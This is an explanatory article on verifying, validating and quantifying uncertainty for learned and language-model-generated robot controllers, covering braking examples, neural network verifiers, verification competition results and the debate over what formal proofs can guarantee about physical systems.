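# Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification for Learned and Generated Robot Control

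## What verification, validation and uncertainty quantification each establish

Engineers use verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (UQ) to find out how far they can trust a machine, program or simulation. In verification, they compare what they built with a written statement of what it must do. In validation, they compare that statement, and any model behind it, with the real world and the intended use. In UQ, they put numbers on the remaining doubt.

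Verification and validation grew partly out of expensive failures. *Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989) traces the software practice to the loss, early in the space age, of an Atlas booster carrying a Mariner payload. The guidance program had computed its steering commands from incorrect radar data because of a misused hyphen. The US Air Force then required an independent review of the guidance equations and the code for all later mission-critical launches. Verification and validation of simulations developed separately. Operations researchers argued over the terms in the 1960s and 1970s, and specialists in computational fluid dynamics, whose calculations competed with wind tunnels, later worked out many of the procedures.

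Both branches apply to robots, because a robot's controller is software and much of its testing happens in simulation. Many new robots also pose a difficulty of their own, because no engineer wrote their controllers.

### Learned and generated controllers

A controller turns sensor readings into commands for the motors. Traditionally an engineer wrote it, as equations and code that a colleague could read.

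A learned controller is a control policy whose behaviour comes from trained parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. One common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the system acts by trial and error, receives rewards or penalties, and learns a mapping from observed states to control actions. Another is to train the network to imitate recorded human demonstrations. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a learned controller that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produces robot actions.

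A generated controller is a control program or plan that a language model writes. For example, a user types "clear the table", and the model writes a short program that calls the robot's existing functions for finding, grasping and placing objects. An engineer may read that program before the robot runs it. The model may also write new programs while the robot is working, and then quite possibly nobody reads them.

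A generated control program is text, so people can inspect it and sometimes prove things about it. A neural network controller has no line of code for "slow down near people". Whether the robot slows down depends on a very large number of weights acting together. Both kinds of controller must still meet the ordinary obligations of engineering. NASA, for instance, applies product verification to an end product whether somebody built, coded, bought or reused it, and there is no obvious reason to exempt code written by a language model.

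In traditional design, every component has a specification, a written or formal statement of what it must and must not do. In a learned component, a set of training examples takes the specification's place, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Ten thousand recordings of a robot stopping near people do not include the requirement "stop within 0.75 metres". An engineer can still write that requirement and check the trained network against it, but the network was not derived from it, and there is no particular reason to expect the network to meet it. Robotics companies often settle on something in between. They write their requirements as objectives and constraints on a list of scenarios, such as a rack of dishes that starts in a slightly different position each time, a pattern the roboticist Tedrake describes in *Deployable Robotics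 (Part II)*.

A safety claim also needs to specify its operating conditions, meaning the places, objects, people and disturbances it covers. These are easy to confuse with the conditions covered by the training data, which the National Academies committee treats as the system's operational domain. If a company trains a robot in one warehouse and sells it to hospitals, the safety claim covers hospitals even though the training data do not.

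### One pair of words, two traditions

Software engineers usually distinguish verification from validation with two questions from Barry Boehm, who wrote the paper *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

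NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* draws the same distinction in more practical terms. A requirement is a sentence containing "shall", and verification is proof that the product meets each such sentence. Validation is evidence that the product does its intended job in its intended environment, for its typical users. NASA lists test, analysis, inspection and demonstration as methods for both, so the method does not determine which one an engineer is doing. A single test drive can serve as verification if she compares the result with the requirement, and as validation if she compares it with what the hospital needed.

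Simulation specialists use the same words for something else. The National Academies published a set of definitions in 2012, the work of a National Research Council committee on the mathematical foundations of all three activities:

- Verification is the process of determining how accurately a computer program solves the equations of the mathematical model. It has two parts. Code verification is a check that the program implements the intended algorithms, and solution verification is an estimate of the numerical error in a particular result.
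- Validation is the process of determining how accurately the model represents the real world, from the perspective of the model's intended uses.
- Uncertainty quantification is the process of quantifying the uncertainties in a model's calculation of a true physical quantity, with the aim of accounting for every source and of finding how much each one contributes.

The two senses of validation are similar, since both involve the real world and an intended use. The two senses of verification differ more. Verification means conformity to a specification in the first tradition and the correct solution of equations in the second. A robot simulator can pass verification in the second sense by solving its equations of motion almost perfectly, while the controller running in it fails verification in the first sense by driving the robot into a wall.

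People have known about this confusion for decades. In *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) compare the simulation definitions with those of the IEEE, the engineering institute whose wording dominates in software. They complain that the IEEE definitions are "referential", meaning that they refer to requirements without indicating what those should be, and that they don't require accuracy. They expected long-term confusion because software and simulation people so often work on the same projects, as they do when a robotics team tests its controllers in simulation.

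Uncertainty quantification (UQ) also has a narrower and a wider sense. *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes it as determining how variations in numerical and physical parameters affect a simulation's outcome. This description omits the possibility that the model has the wrong form, which the 2012 definition includes and which is often the main concern. In machine learning, UQ often means estimating how unsure a network is about one particular input, such as a camera image. Such an estimate can be useful while the robot runs, but it does not by itself establish how safe the robot is.

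Machine learning uses "validation" in yet another sense. A validation set is a portion of the data that developers hold back from training to compare versions of a model and pick settings. It usually comes from the same collection as the training data. A good score on it is evidence that the network has not merely memorised its examples, but does not show that those examples resemble the hospital corridor. An engineer in either of the older traditions would want to know whether they do before calling anything validated.

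### A robot that must stop

Take a mobile robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second, roughly a brisk walk. Its specification has one rule: when an obstacle appears, the robot must come to rest within 0.75 m. The controller needs 0.1 s to react, and then the brakes slow the robot at a constant rate. With speed v, reaction time t and braking a, the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes take effect, here 0.15 m. The second is the braking distance. If the robot decelerates at 2 m/s², this is 2.25/4, or about 0.56 m, for a total of 0.71 m. The robot meets the rule with roughly 4 cm to spare. This is verification in the first tradition, and it proves that the rule holds given the speed, the reaction time and the braking. The proof depends on all three, which are assumptions about the world or the model.

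(For a hand-written controller, "the controller brakes fully after 0.1 s" may be one readable line of code. For a neural network it is a claim about every camera image in which an obstacle might appear, and establishing it is most of the work.)

If somebody then mops the floor, the brakes slow the robot at only 1 m/s² on the wet surface. The braking distance doubles to 1.125 m, and the robot needs 1.28 m in total to stop. It is still moving at about 1 m/s at the 0.75 m mark, where a person may be standing. The calculation was correct, but validation has failed because the model of the floor does not match the building where the robot works.

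It can fail on a dry floor as well. With braking at 2 m/s², the robot takes 0.85 s to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.2 m/s covers about a metre. The rule does not account for people who move, so a robot can obey it perfectly and still collide with someone. In that case, the specification itself does not fit the use.

Suppose next that the team checks the rule in a simulator. At each small time step, the simplest kind of simulator moves the robot forward at its current speed and then lowers the speed. With steps of 0.05 s, this method gives a braking distance of 0.60 m, whereas the exact answer is 0.5625 m. The error is under 4 cm, but it uses up the whole margin, and the simulated robot stops at exactly 0.75 m. Finding such an error is called solution verification, and using shorter steps reduces the error.

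Skipping verification can waste margin or, worse, hide errors in the simulator. If the real brakes deliver 1.875 m/s² instead of 2, the real robot also stops at 0.75 m, and a test drive agrees perfectly with the simulator. They agree only because the simulator's braking value is too high and its time step is too coarse, and the two errors cancel. At 3 m/s, the same simulator underestimates the stopping distance by about 7 cm, an error on the dangerous side. Oberkampf and Trucano warn that offsetting errors can make a result appear validated, which is why they put verification first.

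### Degrees, and degrees of what

Verification measures the difference between the program's solution and the model's exact solution, and validation measures the difference between the model's output and the physical quantity. The National Academies committee of 2012 says that they "are not yes/no questions". How small the difference must be depends on the use. A simulator with a 4 cm error is accurate enough to plan a delivery route but not to check this braking rule.

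This fits a little awkwardly with the software tradition, in which a product either meets a "shall" requirement or does not. The braking example suggests how to reconcile the two. Once the assumptions are fixed, whether the robot stops within 0.75 m has a yes-or-no answer. But reporting only that the controller "passed verification" leaves out how small the margin was. The robot would break the rule if its braking were only 6% weaker than assumed, if its reaction time were 0.13 s, or if its speed were 1.55 m/s.

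The committee also holds that the questions are not well posed until somebody names a quantity of interest, meaning a numerical characteristic of the system that matters to somebody's decision. In its example of a structural part under load, a model may predict the average stress well and the maximum stress badly, so no single statement about "the model's accuracy" covers both. Similarly, a simulator can predict a robot's average stopping distance well and its longest stopping distance in a year very badly. We can therefore answer how far the simulator's stopping distance is from the measured one on a particular floor at a particular speed, but not whether the simulator is "validated" in general.

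Safety, too, must be defined in measurable terms before it can serve as a quantity of interest. The 2025 National Academies committee treats safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when that risk is below a level society tolerates. The committee also compares figures from two fields that report different quantities. One of the best image-recognition networks correctly classifies 97.0% of the pictures in a standard benchmark, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is loose because a misclassified photograph is not an accident, but the gap is so large that better networks alone seem unlikely to close it. The committee thinks engineers have to design the surrounding system, with extra sensors and fault detection, so that the whole system can be more reliable than the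 network.

### How often is the floor too slippery?

In the wet-floor example, the rule allows 0.75 m for stopping. The robot travels 0.15 m before braking begins, which leaves 0.60 m, so it must decelerate at no less than 2.25/(2 × 0.60) = 1.875 m/s² to stay within the limit. Uncertainty quantification estimates how often braking falls below that value across the operating conditions, and how certain that estimate is.

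An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the overrun rate is to average braking. If deceleration is normally distributed across stops, with a mean of 2.2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s², about 1.5% of stops overrun, or one in 66. If the true mean is 2.1 m/s², the share rises to 6.7%, or one in 15. An error of about 5% in the mean therefore makes the true failure rate more than four times the estimate. The effect is this large because overruns occur in the tail of the distribution, where a small shift in the mean greatly changes the probability.

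The variation from stop to stop is aleatory uncertainty, or randomness in the world. Not knowing whether the average is 2.2 or 2.1 is epistemic uncertainty, or a lack of knowledge. The 2012 National Academies committee illustrates the difference with two weapons stockpiles. In the first, 10% of the weapons are duds, distributed at random. The second uses a design based on speculative science that nobody can test, and experts see a 10% chance that the science is wrong and none of the weapons work. Any single weapon has a 10% chance of failing in either stockpile, but the chance that two weapons both fail is 1% in the first and 10% in the second. The chance that every weapon fails is close to zero in a large stockpile of the first kind and still 10% in the second.

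Robots that share a controller are rather like that stockpile. Suppose engineers put the chance of an overrun at 2% for any one stop. If the cause is scattered dust and the stops are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one overrun in 100 stops, and about two is typical. If the 2% is the chance that somebody misread the data sheet for the brakes, there is a 98% chance of no overruns at all and a 2% chance that every robot of that model overruns at every stop. An afternoon of brake tests would settle whether the data sheet was misread. Better tyres might remove the risk from dust, but no amount of testing would.

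Most real cases involve both chance and ignorance. Whether the floor is wet on a given Tuesday is partly chance, but not knowing how often floors are wet in an unsurveyed building is ignorance. Even experts sometimes confuse the two. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* lists "systematic error" as a synonym for aleatoric (aleatory) uncertainty, which is odd because a systematic error, such as a stopwatch always running fast, is not random.

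One way to avoid probabilities is to assume the worst case. If braking might be as low as 1 m/s², the robot can still obey the rule by slowing to 1.1 m/s, which is tolerable. If spilled oil might bring braking down to 0.2 m/s², the limit falls to about 0.5 m/s and the robot is nearly useless. The 2012 committee notes that worst-case analysis is often too conservative, but is powerful when it is not.

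Tedrake quotes a larger example of this pattern from aviation, a European safety study of ACAS II, an airborne system that reduces the risk of mid-air collision. The analysts first calculated how much the system's logic lowers the risk if surveillance is perfect and pilots follow every instruction ideally, using encounters between aircraft from European radar data of 1998 and 2000. They then dropped those assumptions and calculated the risk for the complete system, including imperfect pilots, with an event tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of the separate things that can go wrong. The first figure describes only the logic, while the second comes closer to the risk passengers face, though it still relies on two years of radar data.

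### Beyond the tested conditions

This reliance on old data leads to the hardest part of UQ, which the 2012 committee illustrates with a bowling ball. Someone wants to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 m, but the only tower is 60 m high. The model assumes constant acceleration, and the experimenters pretend to know only that gravitational acceleration is between 8 and 12 m/s². They time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m, with a measurement error of about 0.1 s, and use the times to narrow that range. Fitting unknown parameters to data in this way is called calibration. They then predict the time for a 60 m drop, carry it out, and find that the measured time agrees well with the prediction. This last drop is a validation experiment, and it provides evidence for the model because it was not used in the fitting.

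According to the committee, confidence in the prediction for 100 m remains hard to quantify formally. The model omits air resistance, which hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds but would matter for a basketball. The calculated uncertainty range covers doubt about gravity and measurement error, but not errors in the model itself, such as this omission.

Engineers who test a braking model at 0.5 and 1 m/s and then apply it at 1.5 m/s are extrapolating, as in the bowling ball example, but probably safely, since the physics is simple. Extrapolation is harder to judge for a learned controller. It is easy to tell whether a new case lies within the tested conditions when height is the only variable, but with many variables, as the National Academies committee points out, virtually any new problem lies outside the region that a finite set of observations encloses. A camera image has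 at least thousands of variables, so in that sense a VLA model is extrapolating in almost every situation it meets. When it succeeds, it does so because most of those variables do not matter, and which ones do has to be determined empirically. According to the National Academies committee of 2025, methods for recognising unfamiliar situations assume that the training data already vary in all the important directions, and nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

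The standard advice is to test the parts of the system separately before testing the complete robot. For example, engineers can measure the brakes on a bench, the floor with a friction meter and the camera's delay with a clock. Parts are cheaper to test, and their errors are easier to trace. This approach works less well for a single network that turns camera images into motor commands, because it has few parts to measure separately.

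### Which evidence bears on which activity

| Evidence | Verification | Validation | Uncertainty quantification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Covers every case within its assumptions | None by itself | Can give worst-case limits |
| Physical trials | Can reveal violations, but only in the cases tried | Direct, for the conditions tried | Supply failure counts, and from them confidence bounds (limits from a procedure that is right in a stated share of uses) |
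| Simulation | Can reveal violations in far more cases, inside the model | Only as good as the simulator's own validation | Carries uncertainty in the inputs through to the result |
| Calibrated statistical bounds | Conformity with a stated probability | None beyond the conditions behind the data | Their main purpose |
| Monitors during operation | Check a rule or an assumption as the robot runs | Can flag unfamiliar conditions | Give a level of confidence for the moment |
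| Operating records | Reveal violations that happened | Direct, for actual use | Give rates of rare events, if the record is long enough |

All significant validation evidence ultimately comes from measuring a real robot in a real place. The braking proof would be just as logically valid in a building where every floor is wet, and ten million simulated stops at 2 m/s² would not have revealed that the robot brakes more slowly on a freshly mopped floor.

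All of this evidence is also specific to one version of the controller. Trials of a network count as evidence for its retrained version only if the two are assumed to behave alike. When a language model writes a program while the robot is running, there is no time to test that program in physical trials. The evidence then has to concern something that stays the same from one program to the next: the functions the program may call, an automatic check it must pass before it runs, or the brakes.

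## Mathematical proofs about learned controllers

A mathematical proof about a neural network covers every input in a stated range, including the infinitely many that nobody will test. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs, given a trained network, a range of inputs and a required property of the output. A verifier tries to prove the property or find a counterexample (an input in the range for which the property fails), but it often runs out of time before doing either.

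### A network with two neurons

Suppose a delivery robot drives towards a painted stop line, and a small network sets its speed v, in metres per second, from its distance d to the line, in metres. The network has two neurons. Each applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(d),  h₂ = ReLU(d − 1),  v = h₁ − h₂

The specification says that v must never exceed 1.2 for any d from 0 to 2.

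One way to prove this is constraint solving. The verifier looks for a violation, a distance between 0 and 2 at which v is greater than 1.2, and works through the cases. The first neuron simply outputs d, because d is never negative. The second is off when d is at most 1, and then v = d, which cannot exceed 1. When d is greater than 1 the second neuron is on, and v = d − (d − 1) = 1. Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for every distance in the range. (If the limit were 0.9, the same search would find a counterexample at d = 1.)

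The number of cases to check doubles with every neuron that may be on or off, so 20 such neurons give about a million cases and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Better search methods skip most of them, but the problem is NP-complete (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*), and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Bound propagation avoids the cases by calculating the range of values each part of the network can produce from the range of its inputs. If d lies between 0 and 2, then h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so v lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that v stays within the limit, because 2 is above it. The upper bound is too high because it combines h₁ = 2, which requires the robot to be 2 m away, with h₂ = 0, which requires it to be within 1 m.

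A better method keeps the connection to d by replacing the bent ReLU function with straight lines above and below it. For any slope a between 0 and 1, h₂ is at least a(d − 1), and therefore

v ≤ d − a(d − 1) = (1 − a)d + a ≤ 2 − a

With a = 0 this gives the useless bound of 2 again, but with a = 1 it gives v ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting into cases. Much of the field's progress has come from choosing such slopes well. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises them by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks, and splits neurons into on and off cases where the bounds are still too loose. It won the field's yearly competition in 2026, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

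### Every state the robot can enter

A limit on the commanded speed does not show that the robot stays behind the line. That depends on how the robot moves, how its new position changes the next command, and so on round the loop. A closed-loop proof therefore needs a model of the dynamics as well as the network. Say the robot updates its speed every half second and holds it in between, so that

next d = d − 0.5v

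Reachability analysis computes every state the robot can reach from a given set of starting states. If none of those states is in the forbidden region, the robot is safe within the model. The table shows an example in which the robot starts between 1.8 and 2.0 m from the line.

| Updates | True range of d (m) | Range from simple interval arithmetic (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 to 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.0 |
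| 1 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |

After five updates, the computed range includes negative distances, meaning the robot might have crossed the line, although the real robot is at least 10 cm short of it. The interval method pairs the smallest distance with the highest speed, but this robot is fast only when it is far from the line. The error grows with every update because each one starts from the previous inflated range.

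Real tools reduce this growth by using shapes that preserve more of the relations between variables, such as polynomials with an attached error range, or by cutting the starting set into small pieces and analysing each one separately. The computed set always contains the true one, so if the computed set stays clear of the forbidden region, this proves that the true set does too. An overlap may mean that the controller is dangerous or only that the calculation is crude.

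### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis usually covers a few seconds of motion. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time. It is a function h of the robot's state x that satisfies three inequalities:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state.
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- h(next x) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) for every state with h(x) ≥ 0, where γ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

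Under the third inequality, h can shrink towards zero but never fall below it. A robot that starts with h at or above zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state, because h is negative in all of them. In a continuous-time model, the third inequality becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive α.

For the delivery robot, h = d works. The next distance is d minus half the smaller of d and 1, so it is at least 0.5d, and the third inequality holds with γ = 0.5. This algebra settles the question for every starting distance, whereas the interval calculation could not settle it.

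It was easy because this imaginary robot can change its speed instantly. A robot with mass needs room to brake, so at high speed it can be on the right side of the line but too close to stop before crossing it. With the braking rule from the previous section, a better candidate would be h = d − v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration. Liu's *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* discusses a robot arm working beside a person, where a similar difficulty arises. The arm must keep a minimum distance from the person but controls only its own motion, so the set of states it can stay in is smaller than the set that satisfies the distance rule.

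A Lyapunov function V has a related job, which is to prove that the robot settles at a target. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step:

V(next x) < V(x) for every x other than the target

For the delivery robot, V = d² satisfies the inequality at every positive distance, so the robot approaches the line and stops there. For more complicated robots, the inequality usually holds only in a region around the target, and a proof has to state which region.

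Finding h or V by hand is impractical for most learned controllers, so researchers often train a second network to represent the function. They then combine the controller, the dynamics and this certificate into one large network and give it to an ordinary verifier. The verifier can then check whether h falls below zero, because this is now a property of the network's inputs and outputs, like the speed limit above.

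### What the tools could prove in 2026

The early landmark was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues used them to demonstrate a constraint solver called Reluplex. Its proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes each. They proved the property in 139 problems and found violations in the other 47.

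That year 13 verifiers competed on 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That percentage depends heavily on which problems people submit. The table shows a few problems from this competition and, in the last two rows, from the 2026 ARCH competition, in which four tools analysed neural network controllers in closed loop.

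| Problem | Size of the network | Inputs or states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | 5 | All 186 settled |
| Photograph classification (VGG16) | 138 million parameters | 150,528 | All 18 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 3,072 | 123 of 200 proved by the overall winner |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 2 to 6 | All 12 settled, 6 of them violations |
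| Lyapunov stability of a flat quadrotor model | 275 parameters | 6 | All 80 settled, 12 of them violations |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 12 | Proved by two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 4 | Unsolved |

The 18 properties in the 138-million-parameter result concern small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel, and do not describe anything a robot does over time. The certificates are closer to what robot control requires because they must hold throughout a region of states, but the networks involved have at most a few thousand parameters.

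Adaptive cruise control is a typical problem that closed-loop tools handle well. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons each. A car ahead brakes suddenly, and the following car must stay at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel behind it for the next five seconds. Each of the four tools proved in under four seconds that the controller meets this requirement for a small range of starting speeds and positions.

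The quadrotor was much harder. Its position and velocity could each start anywhere within 0.4 of zero in every direction, and it had to reach a given height within five seconds and stay close to it. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions, leaving a trillionth of the original volume.

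No tool solved the full docking spacecraft problem, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. CORA's computed set grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other craft. They also report that the tools could settle almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some.

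How a controller was trained can affect how hard it is to verify as much as its size does. The ARCH competition included two controllers of identical architecture that steer a simple robot around an obstacle. Researchers trained one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of states at once, to make it less sensitive to small changes. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. Anyone who wants a proof should probably plan for it before training starts.

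### The distance to a VLA model

Neither competition included a VLA model. OpenVLA, an open model that Kim, Pertsch and colleagues released in 2024, has about 7 billion parameters. That is 50 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 and about 100,000 times as many as the docking controller, which has roughly 68,000. VLA models are also built from transformers, and the transformers in that competition's vision benchmark had only two or three layers. The people who submitted them had shrunk them so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

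Larger computers will narrow the gap in size, but specifying the properties to prove is a separate problem. With images, verifiers mostly prove local robustness, meaning that the network's output stays the same when every pixel of a particular picture changes by a tiny amount. Liu contrasts robustness around sampled pictures of pandas, which tools can verify, with robustness for all pictures of pandas, which is what people want. Nobody has a formula for the set of all panda pictures, or for all pictures of a person standing in a corridor.

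One VNN-COMP benchmark, intended to be more realistic, checks whether a network still recognises an object when an indoor robot's camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 cases, but the cases cover only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

Local robustness can be the wrong requirement. Liu gives the example of a network that predicts a human co-worker's next action. A small change in the path of the person's hand may mean that they have switched from reaching for a part to assembling it, in which case the prediction should change.

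Another VNN-COMP benchmark avoids the image problem for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. In place of real images, the researchers used a second network that generates a runway picture from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine of the tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they do not cover a wet runway at dusk if the generator never learned to draw one.

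When a network is too large for a full proof, some tools instead compute probabilistic bounds from sampled inputs, but these bounds do not prove that a property holds for every input. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 survey of the wider field, still identifies the current challenges as scale and the limited range of properties that people can express.

### What the proofs take for granted

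A proof about the network alone depends on exact arithmetic and a correct verifier. Closed-loop proofs and certificates also depend on a model of the dynamics, including the timing of the control loop, and a bound on sensor errors.

The quadrotor's dynamics model in the Lyapunov benchmark is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the equations of flight so that verifiers only have to handle ReLU functions. The stability proof applies to that approximation. Extending it to the equations requires a bound on the approximation error, and extending it to a real quadrotor requires measurements of that quadrotor.

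A proof also depends on the timing assumed in the model. In the ARCH competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range in time, assuming the controller updates its command every 0.05 s. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails.

The system being verified can also include a person. In one ARCH problem, a pilot follows a network's advice to climb or descend but can choose among several accelerations. For one of the starting climb rates, the tools proved that the aircraft avoids a near-collision if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but the same network and starting conditions lead to a near-collision if the pilot always picks the worst one.

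**Sensor error.** The proof about the delivery robot assumed that the network receives the true distance to the line. If the sensor reads 10 cm too far, the robot crosses the line at the sixth update from any starting distance between 1.8 and 2.0 m, and settles 10 cm beyond it. An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 10 cm can subtract 10 cm from each reading and prove the corrected controller safe. This 10 cm bound has to come from measurements of the sensor, and for a camera feeding a large network it is not clear what quantity to measure.

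**Exact arithmetic.** Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but the chip on the robot rounds every result. Earlier VNN-COMP editions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 organisers required counterexamples to lie exactly within the input range and checked the outputs on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in very close cases may still depend on the details of the computation. Rounding hardly matters in the stop-line example, because the true maximum speed is 1 and the limit is 1.2. It matters when a proof succeeds only narrowly, so a simple remedy is to build some margin into the specification.

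A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved something false, but verifiers have bugs. At VNN-COMP 2026, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. The count includes claimed violations with no valid counterexample, so it overstates the number of false proofs. The tool SobolBox received credit for 204 "proved" properties, although it only samples inputs and searches near the extremes, and its own description calls such answers unsound.

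The vision transformer problems show how hard an error can be to detect. A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have found proofs that the other tools missed, or it may be wrong. The competition results don't show which, because a reported proof lost points only when another tool produced a counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had already removed the problems for which they could find one. I would not rely on those 200 proofs to put a robot near people.

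The second-place tool, vibecheck, was written mostly by a language model. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. None of its answers in the main track were counted as incorrect, which is encouraging, but few people would accept a safety claim based on its output alone. Users would not have to trust a verifier if it wrote out each proof in a form that a much simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

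### The dispute over proof and the physical world

Better software can deal with rounding errors and bugs, but the dynamics model and the sensor bounds are claims about physical things. People have argued for forty years about how much this limits what a proof can establish.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, opens with a false alarm from October 1960. An American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon, so the specification omitted it, and a proof that the system met its specification would not have helped.

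Smith argued, roughly, that programmers work from a model of the world and that every model leaves out almost everything. The finished computer acts on the world itself, including the parts the model omits. Because people write the program and its specification in terms of the same model, a proof that the two agree cannot show that the model fits the world. Smith thought mathematics had a well-developed theory of how programs relate to models, but no comparable theory of how models relate to the world.

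James Fetzer, also a philosopher, went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical objects, from programs running on physical machines, which cause physical events. We can prove claims about an algorithm from definitions alone, but to predict what a machine will do, we also need premises about how its circuits behave, and only observation can support those. Fetzer concluded that proof could not guarantee the performance of a running program, even in theory.

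Ten computer scientists, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, signed a furious letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, accusing its editors of irresponsibility. They mainly objected that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, since verification had never aimed to give an absolute guarantee about physical hardware. The logician Jon Barwise took a calmer view in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He thought the dispute was about applied mathematics in general, where people easily confuse a mathematical model with the thing it describes.

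Fetzer's logic seems right, but it applies equally to the calculations behind a bridge, and engineers still do those. The letter is less convincing about what people claimed in public. In the 1980s a British defence laboratory designed a microprocessor called VIPER, and its promoters advertised it as proven correct. Avra Cohn, who did much of the proof work, warned in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that a proof can only cover a description of a chip, not the chip itself. A company that had licensed the design sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims in 1991, but went into liquidation before the case came to court.

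The most ambitious recent case for proof is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Their framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They accept Smith's central point by making the proof relative to the world model, but they dispute how much follows from it.

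They argue that tests cannot give strong assurance about a capable system in untested situations, so safety-critical uses need something more. The world model can be inexact. It can include uncertainty about its parameters or, like the worst-case braking figure for wet floors, allow a range of behaviour where the true behaviour is unknown. A proof that holds for the whole range holds for the real system if its behaviour stays within that range. The guarantee may also be a bound on a probability. If observations start to disagree with the model during operation, the system can switch to a simpler, safer mode.

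Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the models needed for the most important guarantees do not exist. Nobody can simulate a human body well enough to prove that a new substance is harmless, and even with such a simulation, nobody could measure the body's starting state accurately enough. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, replied to critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the guarantees are conditional and quantitative, and that the approach does not depend on certainty about the world.

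By this stage the two sides agree about the logic but disagree about how often a good enough model is available. For a robot, this varies from one part to the next. Engineers can measure a wheeled robot's braking and the error of its range sensor, add a generous margin, and write down bounds that will rarely fail. A proof built on those bounds is worth having, and engineers can at least look for specific violations of them. The problem in Smith's moon example remains, because a margin on deceleration does not protect against an obstacle the sensor cannot detect, such as a glass door.

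No verifier can handle the network in a VLA model that tidies a kitchen, and no one has a mathematical description of the kitchens, the people and the camera images they produce. A proof may still be possible for a small part of such a robot, such as a speed limiter that sits between the network and the motors and relies only on a range sensor. The limiter's barrier certificate would have to hold for every command the network might send, so the proof would not depend on the network's size.

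## Proofs about control programs written by language models

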